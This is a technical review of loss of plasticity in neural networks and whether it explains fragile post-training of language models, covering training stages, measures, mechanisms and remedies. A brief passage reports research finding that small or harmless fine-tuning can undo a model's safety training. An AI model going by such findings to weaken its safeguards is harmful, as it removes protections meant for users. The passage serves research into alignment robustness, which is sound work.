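# Loss of plasticity as an explanation for the fragility of language models under post-training

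## What plasticity is and what it is asked to explain

Plasticity is how well a trained neural network can learn something new with a fixed amount of further training. Long training can reduce it, and researchers have documented this loss of plasticity in continual learning, where a network learns one task after another, and in deep reinforcement learning, where a network learns from the results of its own actions. Large language models also train for a very long time on general text, then go through a shorter round of training meant to make them follow instructions and avoid harmful behavior. The results of that shorter round can be fragile, and loss of plasticity is one possible explanation.

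### The stages of training

A language model is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. It takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. In pretraining, developers run the model over a huge body of text and check the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over the text. The loss on a single token is 0.69 if the model assigned it a probability of 0.5, and 2.30 if the probability was 0.1.

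The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, which measures how fast the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Training moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest version a single step is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\nabla L$ for the gradient and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

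A model fresh from pretraining only continues text. Post-training covers all the later stages of training, which change this behavior. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, gives Llama 3.1 405B Base the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies the right name, then continues with governors, senators and fragments of web-page metadata. Tülu 3 405B, which has been post-trained, answers the same prompt in two sentences and stops.

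Post-training has three main methods. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining but trains the model on prompts paired with good responses, so the loss measures the probability of the response given the prompt. Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better one labeled. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a separate reward model to predict these labels, then train the language model to produce responses that earn higher rewards. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards suits problems whose answers a program can check, such as arithmetic. A fixed rule, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes as a deterministic verifier, scores the model's attempts in place of a learned reward model.

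Developers usually apply the methods in that order, as in *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model. Supervised fine-tuning comes first because without it a model may get no reliable signal from reinforcement learning, or may produce reasoning that nobody can read (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026, *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*). Learning little at the first stage can therefore cause problems at the next.

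### Plasticity and stability

Stability is how well a network keeps what it already knew while it learns something new. Catastrophic forgetting is a severe failure of stability, in which a network loses earlier abilities when it trains on something else. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) treats stability and plasticity as separate goals, and the usual test for forgetting measures only the first. Rofin and colleagues count a language model as having forgotten if its loss on data unrelated to the fine-tuning is much higher afterwards than before, regardless of how well it learned the new task.

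In an invented example, a developer gives two checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) the same 1,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning. Both start at 20 out of 100 on following instructions and 60 on general knowledge. Checkpoint A ends at 25 on instructions and 60 on knowledge, while checkpoint B ends at 50 and 35. A learned little and kept its knowledge score, so its plasticity is low and its stability high. B learned readily but forgot a good deal. Both checkpoints average 42.5 across the two scores, so the average alone doesn't show that they have different problems.

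Real models can look like B, as Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They taught checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model to handle images. The longer a checkpoint had been pretrained, the better it did on the new image task, and the more its scores fell on several older language tests.

But the same checkpoint can resemble A or B depending on the learning rate. Springer and colleagues found that low learning rates during fine-tuning protect old abilities but can leave the new task only partly learned. If checkpoint A would have reached 50 with a higher learning rate, it had the ability to learn, and the rate used was too low. A fine-tuning run at a single learning rate is therefore weak evidence about plasticity.

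Plasticity is also different from capacity, the range of functions a network could represent under some setting of its weights. *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) gives the extreme case of a billion-parameter network whose units have all saturated, meaning their outputs no longer respond to small changes in their inputs. Good settings of the weights still exist, but gradient descent cannot reach them.

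The literature uses these terms inconsistently. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) cites the findings of Springer and colleagues as a case of plasticity loss under another name. Rofin and colleagues, who study the same effect, describe models with very long pretraining as "shifted towards plasticity" because they change and forget easily. These descriptions cannot both be right if plasticity means the ability to learn something new with a fixed amount of training. Scoring the new task and the old abilities separately resolves much of the disagreement.

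### Three ways for post-training to fail

Post-training fragility covers three failures. The model may learn the new objective poorly, as checkpoint A did, or lose old abilities, as checkpoint B did. It may also learn the new behavior and keep the old abilities, but then lose the new behavior after a little more training. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) starts from this third failure, citing earlier findings that a small amount of fine-tuning made safety-trained models unsafe again and that even harmless fine-tuning data weakened the safeguards.

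Loss of plasticity directly predicts only poor learning of the new objective. It could still contribute indirectly to the loss of existing abilities. A developer who sees a model learning slowly may raise the learning rate or train for longer, and the larger change to the weights could cause forgetting. In that case, lowering the learning rate or shortening training again should reduce the forgetting.

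Loss of plasticity explains easy reversal less well. A small amount of data can undo a behavior only if the weights respond quickly to that data, and a network with a general loss of plasticity should be about as hard to corrupt as it was to align. The explanation could still hold if alignment training made only a shallow change, which left little to undo. But we would then need a separate reason why undoing the change is easier than making it, because loss of plasticity does not provide one.

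### Two ways to measure plasticity

One way to detect loss of plasticity is to measure how well a network learns each new task in a sequence. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) built a long sequence of image problems in which a network had to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. Their networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse. Because the tasks are equally hard on average, the decline can only come from the network.

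When tasks get harder, experimenters need another way to measure plasticity. In a second experiment, Dohare and colleagues kept adding image classes, up to 100, and compared the network with one retrained from scratch on the same classes. Earlier training helped at first, but by the end it left the network 5% less accurate than the retrained one.

Neither design carries over easily to language models. The stages of post-training differ in difficulty, and a language model with random weights is a useless baseline because it would learn next to nothing from a few thousand example conversations, so almost any pretrained model would beat it. It makes more sense to compare earlier and later checkpoints of the same model.

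The other method is the held-out probing task. The experimenter stops at intervals, copies the weights, trains the copy on a task that is never part of the main training, records the result and discards the copy. Lyle and colleagues gave their networks 2,000 steps to fit arbitrary targets generated by a random network. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained their models on eight languages in rotation and, after each full round, trained a copy on five billion tokens of Vietnamese.

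Using the same probe task every time controls for difficulty but not for transfer, the help or hindrance that earlier learning brings to a new task. In the Vietnamese experiment, models did better on the probe when the last language before it was English and worse when it was Japanese. These differences often hid the smaller effect of plasticity loss, so for finer measurements the team probed only after languages that affected the learning of Vietnamese to a similar degree.

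### Final score, gain and speed

Whichever design the experimenter picks, they must also choose what to measure. In the invented example, a checkpoint C from later in pretraining might start at 45 on instructions, reach 55 within the first 100 steps and stay there, while checkpoint B climbs steadily from 20 to 50 over the full 1,000. C has the better final score, but B gains more over its base model, 30 points against 10. C is faster at the start, gaining 10 points in the first 100 steps to B's three. It would be hasty to conclude from C's smaller total gain that it has lost plasticity, since it may have had less left to learn.

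Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by measuring the fraction of the starting loss that a network removes in a fixed number of steps $T$:

$$P = \frac{L_0 - L_T}{L_0}$$

Here $L_0$ is the loss on the probe before training on it, and $L_T$ is the loss afterward. The fraction is comparable across checkpoints only if they start from similar losses, so the probe's targets are the network's own current outputs plus random offsets. Every checkpoint then starts about equally far from its targets. Instruction data do not equalize the starting losses, because a longer-trained model often starts with a lower loss.

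Studies of language models measure plasticity differently. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, equate it with the score after fine-tuning. On its own, that score could be higher simply because a model was better before fine-tuning. This objection applies less to their strongest evidence, in which some models with a worse loss after pretraining ended up better after fine-tuning. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, separately report the performance a model reaches with a given amount of reinforcement learning and how steeply performance improves as that amount grows. In their one-billion-parameter language model, both rose with longer pretraining on mathematical text, up to 200 billion tokens, so neither measure shows a loss of plasticity within that range.

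Measures of learning speed can be confounded by the loss at the start of a task. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues use the area under the loss curve during the probe, where a smaller area means faster learning, but the area also shrinks when the loss starts lower. In *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity*, Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) prefer the error at the end of each task, because the jump in error when a new task begins can worsen the average even if the network finishes every task as well as before.

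A developer choosing which checkpoint to release cares about the final score, but showing that pretraining has damaged the ability to learn requires measuring how much or how fast each checkpoint improves. The checkpoints must start from comparable points, and each must be trained with a learning rate that suits it.

### Why the question arises with small models

Researchers measure the length of pretraining relative to a model's size, in tokens per parameter. A 2022 study that produced the model Chinchilla put the best ratio for a fixed amount of computation at roughly 20. Pretraining far beyond that ratio is called overtraining. Developers do it on purpose because the base model keeps improving and a small model is cheaper to run.

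Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reported in *Open-weight models* in August 2025 that the ratio of training tokens to parameters in models with downloadable weights had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Recent models were trained at about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio.

Small models get the most training tokens per parameter because developers often train several sizes on the same amount of text. Meta trained both the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens.

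| Model | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 3-70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 |
| Llama 2-7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 286 |
| Llama 3-8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | about 1,900 |
| LFM2.5-350M | 350 million | 28 trillion | 80,000 |
| LFM2.5-230M | 230 million | 19 trillion | about 83,000 |

The last two come from Liquid AI, a company that builds models for phones and other cheap hardware. At 80,000 tokens per parameter, LFM2.5-350M is at 4,000 times the compute-optimal ratio. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-350M* (2026) reports that the score on IFBench, a test of instruction following, rose from 18.2 for the previous version, pretrained on 10 trillion tokens, to 40.7 for this one. The company also added large-scale reinforcement learning, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the extra pretraining,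 but it does rule out the idea that long pretraining alone ruins a small model for post-training.

Small model size also makes the evidence harder to interpret. A model with 350 million parameters may follow instructions badly because it is too small for the task, in which case it would also have followed them badly after a tenth of the pretraining. Loss of plasticity is a decline in the ability to learn, so demonstrating it requires an earlier checkpoint of the same model that learned better.

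Researchers who think that heavy pretraining makes post-training fragile disagree about how. One view is that long pretraining reduces a model's ability to learn, so it learns less from the same amount of post-training. Another is that long pretraining makes a model easier to damage, so post-training destroys more of what it had already learned, an effect that Springer and colleagues call catastrophic overtraining. A third is that there is so much more pretraining data than alignment data that the model tends to keep its original behavior, or to return to it when training continues.

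## How networks lose the capacity to learn

The evidence that long training can reduce a network's ability to learn comes from networks far smaller than language models. Most of these networks classified small images or controlled simulated agents. The experiments took so little compute that researchers could repeat them dozens of times, recording what changed inside a network as it stopped learning and then trying to undo the changes one at a time.

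### The founding experiments

A company that receives new data every day may want to keep training yesterday's model instead of starting over. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labeled photographs. They trained one network on half of the training images until it stopped improving, then on all of them. They trained another on the full set from random weights. Both fit their training images equally well, but the first network did worse on new images. With plain stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of data, an 18-layer network scored 51.7% when first trained on half the images and 56.2% when trained on the full set from scratch. With Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight, the scores were 74.4% and 78.0%.

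A few passes through the smaller set were enough to hurt generalization. Ash and Adams found learning rates and batch sizes that closed the gap, but with those settings the network more or less started over. Training took about as long as it would have from scratch, and the final weights correlated little with those from the first stage.

Accuracy on unseen images suffered here, whereas many later studies measure whether a network can still fit its training data. Dohare and colleagues consider it unclear whether the same mechanism explains both problems.

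*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer et al., 2022) describes a more drastic failure in an agent learning to make a simulated four-legged robot run. Such agents store their experience in a replay buffer and train on it repeatedly. The researchers let the agent collect 100 data points, updated its networks 100,000 times on those points alone, then returned to normal training. The agent still had not recovered after almost a million more data points.

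Bad data could have explained such a failure, so the team also took the replay buffer of an agent that performed poorly because it had trained too often on its early experience. They gave this buffer to an agent that was identical except for its fresh random weights. The new agent improved quickly and approached the best achievable performance, so the failing agent had collected all the experience it needed but could not learn from it.

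*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, an earlier version of Dohare and colleagues' work, reports that accuracy on a long series of two-class image problems had fallen to 77% by the 2,000th task. The network trained on each task for 250 passes through 1,200 images. Changing the learning rate affected when the decline began but did not prevent it. With the largest rate shown, accuracy was highest on the first two tasks but ended below that of a linear model. With smaller rates, accuracy improved at first and declined later.

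The same team trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that developers also use to align language models. Every 2 million time steps, they changed the friction between the ant's feet and the floor, so the ant had to relearn how to walk. PPO did well until the first change, then got worse and worse. When the friction stayed constant, performance still collapsed after rising for about 3 million steps, which is where experiments of this kind usually stop. By 20 million steps, the ant was failing in every episode. Dohare and colleagues attribute this collapse to both forgetting and loss of plasticity, because the agent lost a good way of walking and then could not relearn one.

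Network size also mattered. In a test that needed less computation, each task scrambled the pixels of handwritten digits in a new way. Networks with 100 units per layer lost the most plasticity, though even those with 10,000 lost some. Lyle and colleagues likewise found in 2023 that widening a network reduced the loss without eliminating it, even at the largest size that fit on one graphics processor. These results fit the suspicion that small language models are affected most, but none of these networks was a language model.

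Dohare and colleagues expect loss of plasticity to cause little trouble for models that developers pretrain once and then fine-tune. The damage builds up over many tasks, and fine-tuning adds only a few, so they doubt that methods for preserving plasticity would improve fine-tuning much. In their experiment with a growing set of image classes, earlier training helped until the network had seen about 40 classes.

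### Why reinforcement learning shows the effect strongly

In ordinary supervised learning, the right answer for a given input stays the same. Many reinforcement learning agents instead train a network $f$ to predict the total future reward of an action, using the target

$$r + \gamma f(\theta', s', a')$$

where $r$ is the reward the agent has just received, $s'$ and $a'$ are the next situation and action, $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1, and $\theta'$ is usually a recent copy of the network's own weights. Whenever the algorithm refreshes that copy, the targets change even for inputs the network has already learned. The inputs change as well, because an agent that improves reaches new situations.

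Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated the effects of changing inputs and changing targets by counting dormant units, whose activity is close to zero relative to the rest of their layer. Game-playing agents accumulated dormant units even when they trained on a fixed set of recorded games, so new inputs were not necessary. When the team also fixed the targets, the number fell. In image classifiers, dormant units also became rarer when the labels stayed fixed, and their number jumped each time the team shuffled the labels.

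Abrupt changes in the training data harm plasticity more than gradual ones. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, trained networks to memorize random labels and periodically replaced a fraction of them, making smaller replacements more often so that the total amount of change was equal. Replacing 1% of the labels at a time did little harm, but replacing 10% at a time caused plasticity to decline rapidly.

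They also found that networks can lose plasticity without a change of task. Networks that first learned to output numbers with a large average value were slower to fit new targets afterward, and a larger average slowed them more. Predictions of future reward can also grow to have a large average. In one of the team's test problems, these predictions contained a constant part of about $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 when $\gamma$ is 0.99.

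By these measures, pretraining seems to pose only a mild risk to a language model's plasticity. Developers usually shuffle the text, and the model predicts probabilities rather than numbers that keep growing. Training changes abruptly when post-training begins.

### Units that stop responding

Most of the networks in these experiments use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass a positive input through unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Researchers call a unit dead if its input is negative for every example. Its output is then always zero, and a small change to its incoming weights makes no difference, so the gradient for those weights is zero and gradient descent does not update them.

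Sokar and colleagues' definition of dormancy also covers units that still respond faintly. The score of unit $i$ in a layer of $H$ units is

$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}\,|h_k(x)|}$$

where $h_i(x)$ is the unit's activation on input $x$ and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over inputs. In a layer of four units whose mean absolute activations are 2, 1, 0.99 and 0.01, the layer's mean is 1, so the last unit scores 0.01. A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a chosen threshold. This one is dormant at a threshold of 0.1, which Sokar and colleagues used in most tests of their remedy, but not at zero, which they used for their initial measurements. Counts of dormant units are therefore comparable only at the same threshold.

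Dormant units mostly stayed dormant in these agents, and removing them did not change performance. When a network with many dormant units was trained to imitate a stronger agent, it did worse than a randomly initialized network given the same task, and its number of dormant units kept rising.

A ReLU unit can also fail if its input is always positive, because it then passes that input on unchanged. Gradients still flow through the unit, but it adds no nonlinearity to the network. Lyle and colleagues call this a zombie unit.

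Both failures occur mostly just after a change of task. Lyle and colleagues trained a network to memorize one set of random labels, then trained it on another. Early in the second round, while the network was unlearning confident predictions that were now wrong, the updates tended to push a unit's input up for all images or down for all images. Because the gradients were large, these pushes moved many units out of the range where they respond to some images and not others. Some units recovered once the network began to fit the new labels.

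Adam can make this phase worse. Its step for each weight is

$$\Delta = \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

where $m$ is a running average of the gradient, $v$ a running average of its square, and $\epsilon$ a small constant. With the usual settings, each step replaces 10% of $m$ but only 0.1% of $v$. Suppose a weight's gradient has long been 0.01 and jumps to 1 when the task changes. Before the jump $m/\sqrt{v}$ is 1. Ten steps later, $m$ is about 0.65 and $\sqrt{v}$ about 0.10, so the step is 6.5 times its normal size.

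Lyle and colleagues showed in 2023 that this instability could kill most of a network's ReLUs, and that a larger $\epsilon$ and a $v$ that updates faster prevented it in their experiment. Dohare and colleagues replaced 1% of both averages at each step, which would cut the tenth step in this example to about a third of its normal size. With this change, the ant walked much better, but its performance still declined after repeated changes in friction.

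### Growing weights and shrinking steps

Weights tend to grow during training. The consequences depend on whether the network has normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside it to a standard size. If a normalization layer follows a set of weights $\theta$, multiplying those weights by any positive number $c$ leaves the output unchanged, so $f(c\theta) = f(\theta)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $\theta$ gives $c\,\nabla f(c\theta) = \nabla f(\theta)$, or

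$$\nabla f(c\theta) = \frac{1}{c}\,\nabla f(\theta)$$

Doubling the weights therefore halves the gradient.

How much a step changes such a network depends on the step's size relative to the weights, the effective learning rate. Under plain gradient descent, doubling the weights halves the step and doubles the length to compare it with, so the relative change falls to a quarter. Adam divides by a running estimate of the gradient's size, which roughly cancels the halving. The step keeps its length, and the relative change falls only to half. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning*, accordingly define the effective learning rate as

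$$\tilde{\eta} = \frac{\eta}{\|\theta\|^2} \ \text{ for plain gradient descent,} \qquad \tilde{\eta} = \frac{\eta}{\|\theta\|} \ \text{ for steps of fixed length}$$

where $\|\theta\|$ is the length of the weight vector. With a learning rate of 0.1, weights of length 10 and a gradient of length 1, each step changes the weights by 1%. At length 20, the change is 0.25% under plain gradient descent and 0.5% with fixed-length steps.

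Normalization also causes some of the growth. Because stretching the weights does not affect the output, the gradient has no component along the weight vector, and each step of plain gradient descent is at right angles to it. By Pythagoras's theorem, the new weights are then longer than the old ones:

$$\|\theta_{\text{new}}\|^2 = \|\theta\|^2 + \|\Delta\|^2$$

Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, can balance this growth. *Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks* (2019) describes the resulting equilibrium. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (2017) concludes that in a normalized network, a penalty on large weights acts by changing the effective learning rate and does not prevent overfitting, which is what developers intend it to do.

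Lyle and colleagues trained small image networks on 500 successive sets of random labels. The weights grew whether or not the networks used normalization. The gradients grew to unstable values in the networks without normalization but shrank in the normalized networks, which learned later tasks less well. When the team rescaled the weights to their original length after every task, the normalized networks kept learning as well as fresh ones. Because the rescaling did not change what the networks computed, this is unusually direct evidence that weight growth caused the decline.

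### Fewer directions to learn in

The units in a layer can remain active and still become redundant. To measure this, researchers feed a network many inputs, record a layer's activations as a matrix and compute its singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$, which measure how far the activations extend along a set of perpendicular directions. Dohare and colleagues turn each into a share $p_k = \sigma_k / \sum_j \sigma_j$ and define the effective rank as

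$$\text{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big)$$

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4, and a single nonzero one gives 1. If four singular values have shares of 0.94, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02 of their sum, the effective rank is about 1.3, because one direction accounts for almost all of the total.

Another common measure counts how many of the largest singular values are needed for their sum to exceed 99% of the total. In the same example the count is 4, because the first three reach only 98%. Some papers also call this count the effective rank, so two reports of falling rank may describe different changes.

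A low rank need not hurt performance on the current task, and training often leads to simple, low-rank solutions. Dohare and colleagues suggest that these solutions become a problem when the network starts learning the next task from them, because they provide few distinct features to build on.

Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, give a mathematical explanation of why gradient descent does not restore the lost variety. They look for regions of weight space where the gradient never points out of the region. Permanently saturated units create one such region, since their incoming weights receive no gradient.

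Cloned units can also limit a network's capacity to learn. If two units have identical incoming and outgoing weights, they produce the same activation and receive the same error signal. The gradient for a weight is the product of the activation at one end and the error signal at the other, so the clones get identical updates and remain clones. The proof of this result also covers units whose individual weights differ, if certain sums of the weights match. The result holds for any data and applies to plain gradient descent, momentum and Adam, although weight decay can break some of the symmetries.

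The team confirmed this by widening a trained network with exact copies of its units. Under ordinary training, the copies stayed identical. In a simple network, a single step with random noise 1% as large as the gradient began to separate them, but in an image transformer they separated only slightly. Dropout, which silences random units during training, also separated the copies. Yet Dohare and colleagues found that dropout worsened loss of plasticity in their digit experiments, so exact copies were probably not the main problem there.

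*SingularClip* (Kastner, De La Vega and Farahmand, 2026) traces another cause to the singular values of the weight matrices. These are the factors by which a matrix stretches or shrinks signals in different directions, and they also scale the error signal as it passes back through the network. If a matrix has singular values of 3 and 0.001, an error along the weak direction reaches earlier layers at 1/3,000 the strength of an equal error along the strong one. This does little harm while the task stays the same, because the errors tend to line up with the strong directions, but a new task may require the weak ones.

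The team tested this by initializing networks with the same overall weight size but different numbers of strong directions. Those with fewer took more steps to fit a set of handwritten digits. Their theory, for a simplified two-layer linear network, gives a minimum learning time that grows with the logarithm of the imbalance, so a tenfold increase in the imbalance adds a fixed amount to that minimum rather than multiplying it by ten.

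### Curvature

The gradient describes the slope of the loss at the current weights. The Hessian, $H$, is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how that slope changes as the weights move. For a small change $\delta$,

$$L(\theta+\delta) \approx L(\theta) + \nabla L(\theta)^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

Each eigenvector of $H$ is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue is the curvature in that direction. The largest eigenvalue is a common measure of sharpness.

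The two-weight loss $L = \tfrac{1}{2}(100a^2 + 0.01b^2)$ has a Hessian with eigenvalues 100 and 0.01. With a learning rate of 0.01, $a$ reaches its best value in one step, while $b$ covers less than a tenth of the distance in 1,000 steps. With a learning rate above 0.02, $a$ would overshoot by more at each step. The steep direction therefore limits the learning rate, which makes progress in the flat direction too slow to finish in a fixed number of steps.

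Training can make the loss landscape harder to descend. In 2023, Lyle and colleagues compared a network trained by gradient descent with a copy that took random steps of the same length. The landscape became sharper for both, but the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian grew much faster under gradient descent. When the researchers trained successive checkpoints of an agent's network on new targets, later checkpoints improved more slowly but did not get stuck at a higher loss, which would have pointed to bad local minima.

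Lewandowski and colleagues studied how many directions have appreciable curvature, which sharpness does not capture. The full Hessian is too large to compute, so they approximated it from the gradients of individual examples. A small move at right angles to all of those gradients changes no example's loss, so it does not help the network learn the task. They counted the remaining directions at the start of each new task, using the 99% rule, and found that the number fell as networks lost plasticity.

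In *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Prakash, He and colleagues (2026) tracked all the eigenvalues across Dohare and colleagues' series of image problems. At the 50th task, many were clearly positive. By the 300th, most had collapsed toward zero and only a few remained far from it. The researchers prove that, for a simplified network, success on a new task depends on how much of the task's error lies in directions with enough curvature for learning within the allotted steps.

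### Testing the causal claims

Dead units, large weights and low rank often accompany loss of plasticity, but they could be by-products. In 2023 Lyle and colleagues reasoned that a cause should have a consistent relationship with plasticity, and trained 128 agents on a range of simple problems to check. For each of four measures (weight size, weight rank, feature rank and the number of dead units), they found one problem where the measure rose with plasticity and another where it fell. For example, larger weights accompanied more loss of plasticity on CIFAR-10 images but slightly less on handwritten digits.

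Lewandowski and colleagues found counterexamples by changing only the activation function, the rule that turns a unit's input into its output. They trained networks on 1,280 handwritten digits whose labels they repeatedly shuffled. Networks with ReLUs lost plasticity, and so did networks with leaky ReLUs, which keep a small slope for negative inputs. The leaky networks' updates grew larger over time, so vanishing updates cannot explain their loss of plasticity. Networks with tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, kept their plasticity on this problem even though their feature rank fell. A leaky network still lost plasticity when an added penalty kept its rank high.

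These results show that no single older explanation is sufficient in every setting, but a factor can contribute to plasticity loss without consistently correlating with it. For example, Lyle and colleagues noted in 2024 that if weight growth saturates all of a network's units, gradients stop flowing and the weights stop growing, so the worst-damaged networks may have smaller weights than healthier ones. They concluded that plasticity loss has several independent mechanisms, and that blocking one does not stop the others.

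Large targets and repeated relabeling both made the gradients for different inputs overlap more than in a fresh network, so correcting one answer disturbed others. Loss of curvature may also result from several kinds of damage. For instance, a dead unit leaves the training loss flat in the directions of its incoming weights. Curvature would then be a better indicator of lost plasticity than any single older sign, but not a separate cause.

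*Load Balancing Neurons* (Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling, 2026) shows that a count of inactive units can be misleading. It measured each unit's firing rate, the fraction of inputs for which the unit is active, in the same series of image problems. Resetting dormant units left almost no units with firing rates near zero, but many of the rest then fired on 75% to 95% of inputs, and accuracy was lower than with the other remedies. Another remedy left many units near zero but gave higher accuracy. The full distribution of firing rates tracked plasticity more closely than the count did, because it also includes units that are almost always active.

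### Remedies and what they treat

Dohare and colleagues compared several methods on the scrambled digits. An L2 penalty keeps the weights small by adding their squared size to the loss. Shrink and perturb, which Ash and Adams devised, shrinks all the weights and adds a little noise. Continual backpropagation resets a few little-used units throughout training.

| Method | Weight size | Dead units | Effective rank | Learning on later tasks |
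|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | grows | increase | falls | declines |
| L2 penalty | stops growing | increase | falls | declines less |
| Shrink and perturb | stops growing | fewer | lower than in ordinary training | almost no decline |
| Continual backpropagation | stops growing | almost none | stays high | no decline |
| Dropout | as in ordinary training | as in ordinary training | as in ordinary training | declines more |
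| Adam | as in ordinary training | about 60% | drops sharply early on | declines severely |

The weights were small with every method that worked. Shrink and perturb worked even though the effective rank was low, and none of the three signs explains why dropout was harmful.

**Resetting units** treats dormancy. Sokar and colleagues' method, ReDo, periodically gives dormant units new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, which barely changes the network's output. It kept the performance of game-playing agents from collapsing when they trained more often on each piece of experience. Continual backpropagation resets the units with the lowest product of activity and outgoing weight size, but spares new units until they have had time to become useful. In one layer of 512 units, it replaced about one unit every 200 updates. On the 5,000th image task, it reached its best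 accuracy in about 10 passes through the data, compared with 125 for a network restarted from random weights.

Nikishin and colleagues reset whole layers instead, which removes the damage regardless of its cause. On 26 Atari games, periodically resetting the final layer raised an agent's typical score, relative to human play, from 0.38 to 0.48. On simulated robots, resetting another agent's entire networks raised its score from 501 to 656. Both agents relearned from the experience kept in their replay buffers, and emptying the buffer at each reset badly hurt performance. An agent without a large store of experience would have to relearn from scratch.

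**Shrink and perturb** replaces each weight $\theta_i$ with

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \lambda\theta_i + \text{noise}, \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1$$

before training on new data. In a simple ReLU network with two layers and no constant terms, halving the weights divides the outputs by four. If the outputs for two classes were 8 and 4, they become 2 and 1. The network still prefers the same class, but its confidence drops from 98% to 73%. Ash and Adams found that new examples otherwise produce much larger gradients than familiar ones, and that shrinking brings the two closer together. Shrinking also counters weight growth, while the noise can revive dead units and separate clones.

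**Normalization with weight regularization** addresses two causes of plasticity loss. Normalizing the inputs to the units keeps them in a range where the units respond selectively. It also links the units in a layer through their shared average and spread, so a dead unit still receives a small gradient, which Adam can scale up into a useful step. Weight growth would lower the effective learning rate of a normalized network, but regularization limits that growth.

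In 2024 Lyle and colleagues found this combination the most reliable of those they tried on image tasks, where accuracy tended to rise over 20 successive changes. Dohare and colleagues found that normalization alone helped at first but made later learning worse, as unchecked weight growth would. Their network for the growing set of image classes used both methods and still lost plasticity, so the combination is not a complete cure.

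L2 regularization is also harder to apply in reinforcement learning. Lyle and colleagues found that L2 penalties interfered with learning in game-playing agents. In their study of effective learning rates, they explain that these agents benefit when growing weights gradually reduce the step size. Their alternative, Normalize-and-Project, holds the weights at a fixed length and sets the learning rate with an explicit schedule. After 400 million frames on a sequence of Atari games, an agent trained this way outperformed a standard agent with fresh weights.

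Newer methods address narrower causes. SingularClip periodically forces every singular value of a weight matrix to lie between $1/c$ and $c$, with $c$ set to 2 for image tasks and 4 for reinforcement learning. Limiting only the largest values would stop the weights from growing, but the smallest could keep shrinking and the imbalance would remain. Robine and colleagues instead adjust each unit's threshold to keep its firing rate within a target range. On both of their image benchmarks, this matched or beat the resetting methods, and it does not erase a unit's learned features as resetting does.

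## The view that long pretraining reduces the ability to learn

Until recently, the argument that language models lose plasticity relied on an analogy with image classifiers and simulated agents. The training of those systems changed more abruptly than ordinary pretraining does, so the analogy might not hold.

If long pretraining reduces the ability to learn, a late checkpoint should gain less than an earlier one from the same post-training. On this view, instructions and safety rules are new material like any other, so alignment needs no special explanation. The effect should be largest in small models, since they have narrower layers and are trained on the most tokens per parameter.

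### Eight languages in rotation

The most direct evidence comes from a June 2026 study by Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues at the AI company Zyphra. They trained eight GPT-style transformer language models with between 5 million and 314 million parameters, not counting the embeddings (the weights that convert tokens into lists of numbers).

The team trained each model on 5 billion tokens of English, then the same amount of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, and then started again with English. They reset the optimizer at every change of language, which guards against the oversized steps that outdated gradient averages can cause. They held the learning rate constant after a short warm-up, so learning-rate decay was not a second difference between early and late checkpoints.

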